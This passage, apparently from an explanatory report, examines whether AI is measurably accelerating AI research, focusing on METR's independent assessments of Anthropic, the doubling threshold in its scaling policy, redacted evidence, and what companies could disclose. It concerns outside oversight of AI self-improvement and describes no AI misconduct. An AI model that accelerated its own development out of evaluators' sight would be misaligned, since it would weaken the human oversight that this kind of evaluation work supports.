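The next year of losses will also help show whether a backlog was the main cause of the fall, because a backlog runs out. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. From the unreleased model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach that range in two and a half to four months at METR's rate for 2026, or in about one and a half to two and a half years at the rate before 2026. A return to the slower rate would support gw's account. Continued rapid progress would count against it, though larger training runs could still be the cause.

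Deliberate delays could make this test harder to interpret. Pachocki published the figures partly to propose that companies pause at agreed levels of loss until they can monitor their models better. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to 机器之心. If loss falls more slowly in 2027, outsiders will need the start date of each training run to tell whether the companies ran out of improvements or chose to wait.

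## Can the companies' claims be checked from outside?

Most of the evidence that could show how much AI speeds up research is in the companies' own records. The companies choose what to publish, and they have reasons both to exaggerate the speedup and to play it down.

### Incentives in both directions

A company that sells coding agents wants customers to believe that agents make people much more productive, and investors may pay more for a company whose research is accelerating. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic's code figures were unaudited and appeared days after the company filed to go public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as making recursive self-improvement its core business plan, without which it would lose to its rivals. A company with that plan has an interest in showing progress.

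But a large speedup can also attract regulation, show competitors that a method is worth copying, or create extra duties under a company's own safety policy. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic would have to write more comprehensive risk reports if it became less confident that its model could not automate research. This gives the company a reason to conclude that the model can't.

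We can't tell from a company's incentives whether a particular figure is too high or too low. In April 2026, Anthropic published its staff's estimate of a fourfold gain in output and its own view that overall progress had less than doubled. A sceptic could dismiss the fourfold gain as marketing, while someone worried about safety could dismiss the lower figure as a way to avoid extra duties. Outsiders can't settle such disputes unless they see the evidence or trust someone who has seen it.

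### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions in the July 2026 version. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automating AI research caused the change, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

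Between June and July, Anthropic's wording changed from "well short of" a sustained doubling to "short of" one. In August, Anthropic wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, 2026). It had become less confident in this judgement because models were scoring so high on its most concrete tests that the tests could no longer measure further improvement.

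Anthropic also wrote a private version of the August report, which METR was able to read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differed. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

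METR's criticism is fair. A company could truthfully write "less than two" whether its estimate was 1.2 or 1.97, but outsiders would have much more reason to expect the company to cross the threshold soon if the estimate was 1.97.

### METR's review of the February report

METR had examined an earlier Anthropic risk report. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

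In its May review, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. One serious problem was that the lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50%". If all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance, they would have given the same answer as people who thought it was impossible.

METR also thought the survey's wording could push people towards reassuring answers. The wording described the survey as one of Anthropic's main inputs for deciding whether the model required a higher safety level, and a table heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up with the five employees whose answers were not reassuring, but not with those whose answers implied low risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, although it received only summaries of them. One of the five never directly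 said that the model fell short of the threshold, yet Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met it.

METR's other main objection was that AI can speed up research dramatically without replacing researchers. Progress could become much faster if AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people chose only the overall direction. A threshold based on the pace of progress would detect this change, which a survey about replacing an entry-level researcher could miss.

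METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the report. METR had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a risky field of science. Much of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so it could not have helped the company decide whether the release was safe.

Anthropic had the right to redact sensitive information from this review and to veto its publication, but did neither. METR's next investigation went much further, and Anthropic redacted a great deal of it.

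### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR investigated whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It also saw measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model.

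Brinsa notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so METR relied on Anthropic's scores. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, although METR got more access than it had expected. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions and took no payment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

METR dated each model from when most Anthropic employees could use it. Public release dates can be misleading, because a company may use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. If one model reaches the public six months after staff get it and the next takes only one month, their public release dates will be five months closer together than the dates staff got them.

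METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. It compared the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Analysis | Recent rate as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

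The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the range from 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to the overall uncertainty.

METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies', in which case the index could understate how good they are. The public ECI scores discussed earlier also suggest an increase of about 1.4 times for the best models since GPT-5, so the doubling may be specific to Anthropic.

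Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear goals and gradable results. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR is uncertain how far this finding extends to other work, and the judgement drew partly on evidence that METR could not publish.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

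METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI, and the published interviews support more than one explanation. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favoured an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

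We can convert METR's estimate into an overall research speedup. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would have been 1.2 times the old rate. The overall research speedup is therefore 2 / 1.2, or about 1.67. The table applies the same 80% share to other possible rates.

| Current pace relative to the old rate | Pace without AI | Overall research speedup |
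|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| 1.4 | 1.08 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 2.14 |

In its August statement, Anthropic compared its progress with the progress it would have made without AI, while METR's main estimate compared two periods, so the two are easier to reconcile than they first appear.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, argues that doubling the pace of AI progress would require a very large increase in researchers' productivity. If better methods provide two-thirds of the progress and larger training runs the rest, methods must improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total. If methods provide half, they must improve three times as fast.

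Cotra then assumes that labour and computing power matter about equally in finding better methods, so the uplift has to be the square of the speedup in methods. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for that speedup, to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration, which gives an uplift of roughly four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps ten times.

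This is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in October. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. But they voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Different assumptions also give a much smaller uplift. Under Redwood Research's formula, an overall research speedup of 1.67 requires an uplift of only about 3.5, before allowing for improvements becoming harder to find.

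METR found that AI was not yet making highly significant contributions entirely on its own to the most important parts of model training. The acceleration METR measured therefore came mainly from AI helping people with their research. However, researchers described "signs of life" that suggested AI might soon make such contributions on its own.

### What readers cannot check

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying that the confidential details might help its competitors. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra notes that Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

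Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He acknowledged that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster. This is plausible, because if Anthropic has found a much cheaper way to train models, the evidence of its progress may also give competitors a good idea of what to try.

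The redacted evidence might not settle the matter even if it were public. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. An expert with access to the same records could reasonably have reached a different estimate.

METR's independence also matters. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

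There is also reason to take METR's judgement seriously, because it was not looking to confirm something it already believed. Its own experiments had repeatedly cast doubt on large claims about productivity, and Mowshowitz writes that its team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But Anthropic supplied the evidence, and nobody outside the project can check whether METR weighed it correctly.

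### A jump or a faster trend?

A line fitted to a few models can make a single large improvement look like a lasting change of pace. Suppose a company's score normally rises by 15 points a year, and a new, larger type of model adds 10 points once. The score rises by 25 points that year, about 1.7 times the usual amount, and by 15 again the next year.

This matters because Anthropic's Mythos models were a new type and probably larger than its Opus models. After METR published its assessment, dprkay redrew the AECI chart with different selections of models and different trend lines (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). A jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fitted the data quite well. If the steeper slope began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, it was 1.69 times as steep.

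dprkay's reason for adding a delay was that a better model takes time to affect progress. Researchers have to learn to use it, and their new methods then have to go into a training run. If the slope became steeper as soon as Mythos arrived, an earlier model such as Opus 4.5 is a more likely cause.

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, which seems to count against the idea that a larger model caused a jump. But dprkay suggests that METR may have meant only the change in slope. Mythos Preview was also far better than Opus 4.7. If better methods explained the whole difference, Anthropic must have used unusually little compute on Opus 4.7.

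A jump alone does not explain the data, though. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models could fit that explanation, but argues that the unreleased models rule it out. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. dprkay agrees that METR's data count against a jump with no later acceleration. When dprkay removed the Mythos models, the remaining models improved faster, at about 35 points a year compared with 29 on METR's recent trend. One explanation is that Anthropic used Mythos to train its smaller models, which would let them catch up for a while.

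dprkay's own best guess is that progress had doubled by the time of METR's report, but was closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026. The disagreement with METR is therefore mostly about when the acceleration happened and what caused it. A mixture of a jump and a milder acceleration would mean that AI contributed less to the past year's gains than a simple doubling suggests. The scores are also uncertain enough that dprkay considers it possible that the apparent changes are noise.

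The estimate also depends on the starting period. If Anthropic was progressing unusually slowly before October 2025, an ordinary pace afterwards would look like an acceleration. METR lists this among the ways its estimate could be too high. The estimate could also be too low, because newer models are close to the maximum score on many benchmarks.

### Did Anthropic cross its threshold?

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July 15 models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already met the threshold, which serves as an early warning sign. In early November, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic already had.

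On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic filed another amendment stating that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that the decision rested on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the amendment, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

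Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's expected progress. The policy allows Anthropic to count acceleration it expects, so the company can act before the acceleration is complete. This makes the threshold more useful as a warning, but it also makes the decision harder to check. The evidence Anthropic redacted included the forecasts that METR saw.

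METR's estimate of a doubling does not settle the question by itself either. METR compared recent progress with average progress from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was 20% higher than METR's average, a doubling by METR's measure would be only 1.67 times the policy's baseline. People can also disagree about whether a doubling is "plausibly attributable" to AI if AI caused 80% of it.

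Anthropic's announcement shows why it is hard to judge a claim by the incentives behind it. Anthropic warned of a risk and drew new attention to its own safety duties. It also told investors, shortly before they could buy shares, that it expected its research to accelerate dramatically.

### What companies could report

METR's review of the February report recommended that companies track algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs over time, which would show whether they were getting more progress from the same resources. METR also recommended surveying more staff, wording the questions neutrally and letting respondents give any probability. It wanted Anthropic to report how long respondents had used the model, since people with little experience of a model may misjudge what it can do.

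One reader of Redwood Research's blog suggested that outside researchers write a survey for companies to give their own staff, because the companies might not know which questions to ask. Another objected that the share of work AI does and the speedup on people's current tasks are relatively useless measures, because AI changes what work a company chooses to do. This objection also applies to Anthropic's September finding that Claude led about 26% of its research work.

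Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed a wider set of measures of AI research automation, including how companies divide research spending between people and equipment, and how researchers spend their time. Records of researchers' time would be especially useful for checking estimates like Kwa's.

To check claims about the overall research speedup, outsiders would benefit most from a record of every major internal model, including those never released, with its benchmark scores, its training compute and the date staff could first use it. Companies could publish this record after a delay. Outsiders could then test whether a model was unusually good because it was larger, and whether progress sped up after researchers gained access to better agents.

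Companies could publish growth rates without revealing their methods. For example, a company could report that its algorithmic efficiency grew threefold last year and fourfold this year. Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, so it may consider even these figures too revealing. A company that publishes alone also gives its competitors information without getting any in return.

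Mandatory reporting would reduce that disadvantage, because every company would have to disclose the same information. OpenAI has called for mandatory tracking. Regulators would first need precise definitions. Lorica argues that METR's findings make it more urgent to decide what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. Regulators should also require an estimate and a range, since a statement that a company is below two can hide how close it is to two.

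Some evidence will remain too sensitive to publish, so outside evaluators would still need access to it. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic is willing to host such evaluators without waiting for its competitors to do the same. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let lawmakers see the full METR report. A second team of evaluators with the same access as METR could test its conclusions more directly. If both teams estimated AI's share of the acceleration independently, the public would learn how much the result depends on who examines the evidence, even if the evidence stayed secret.
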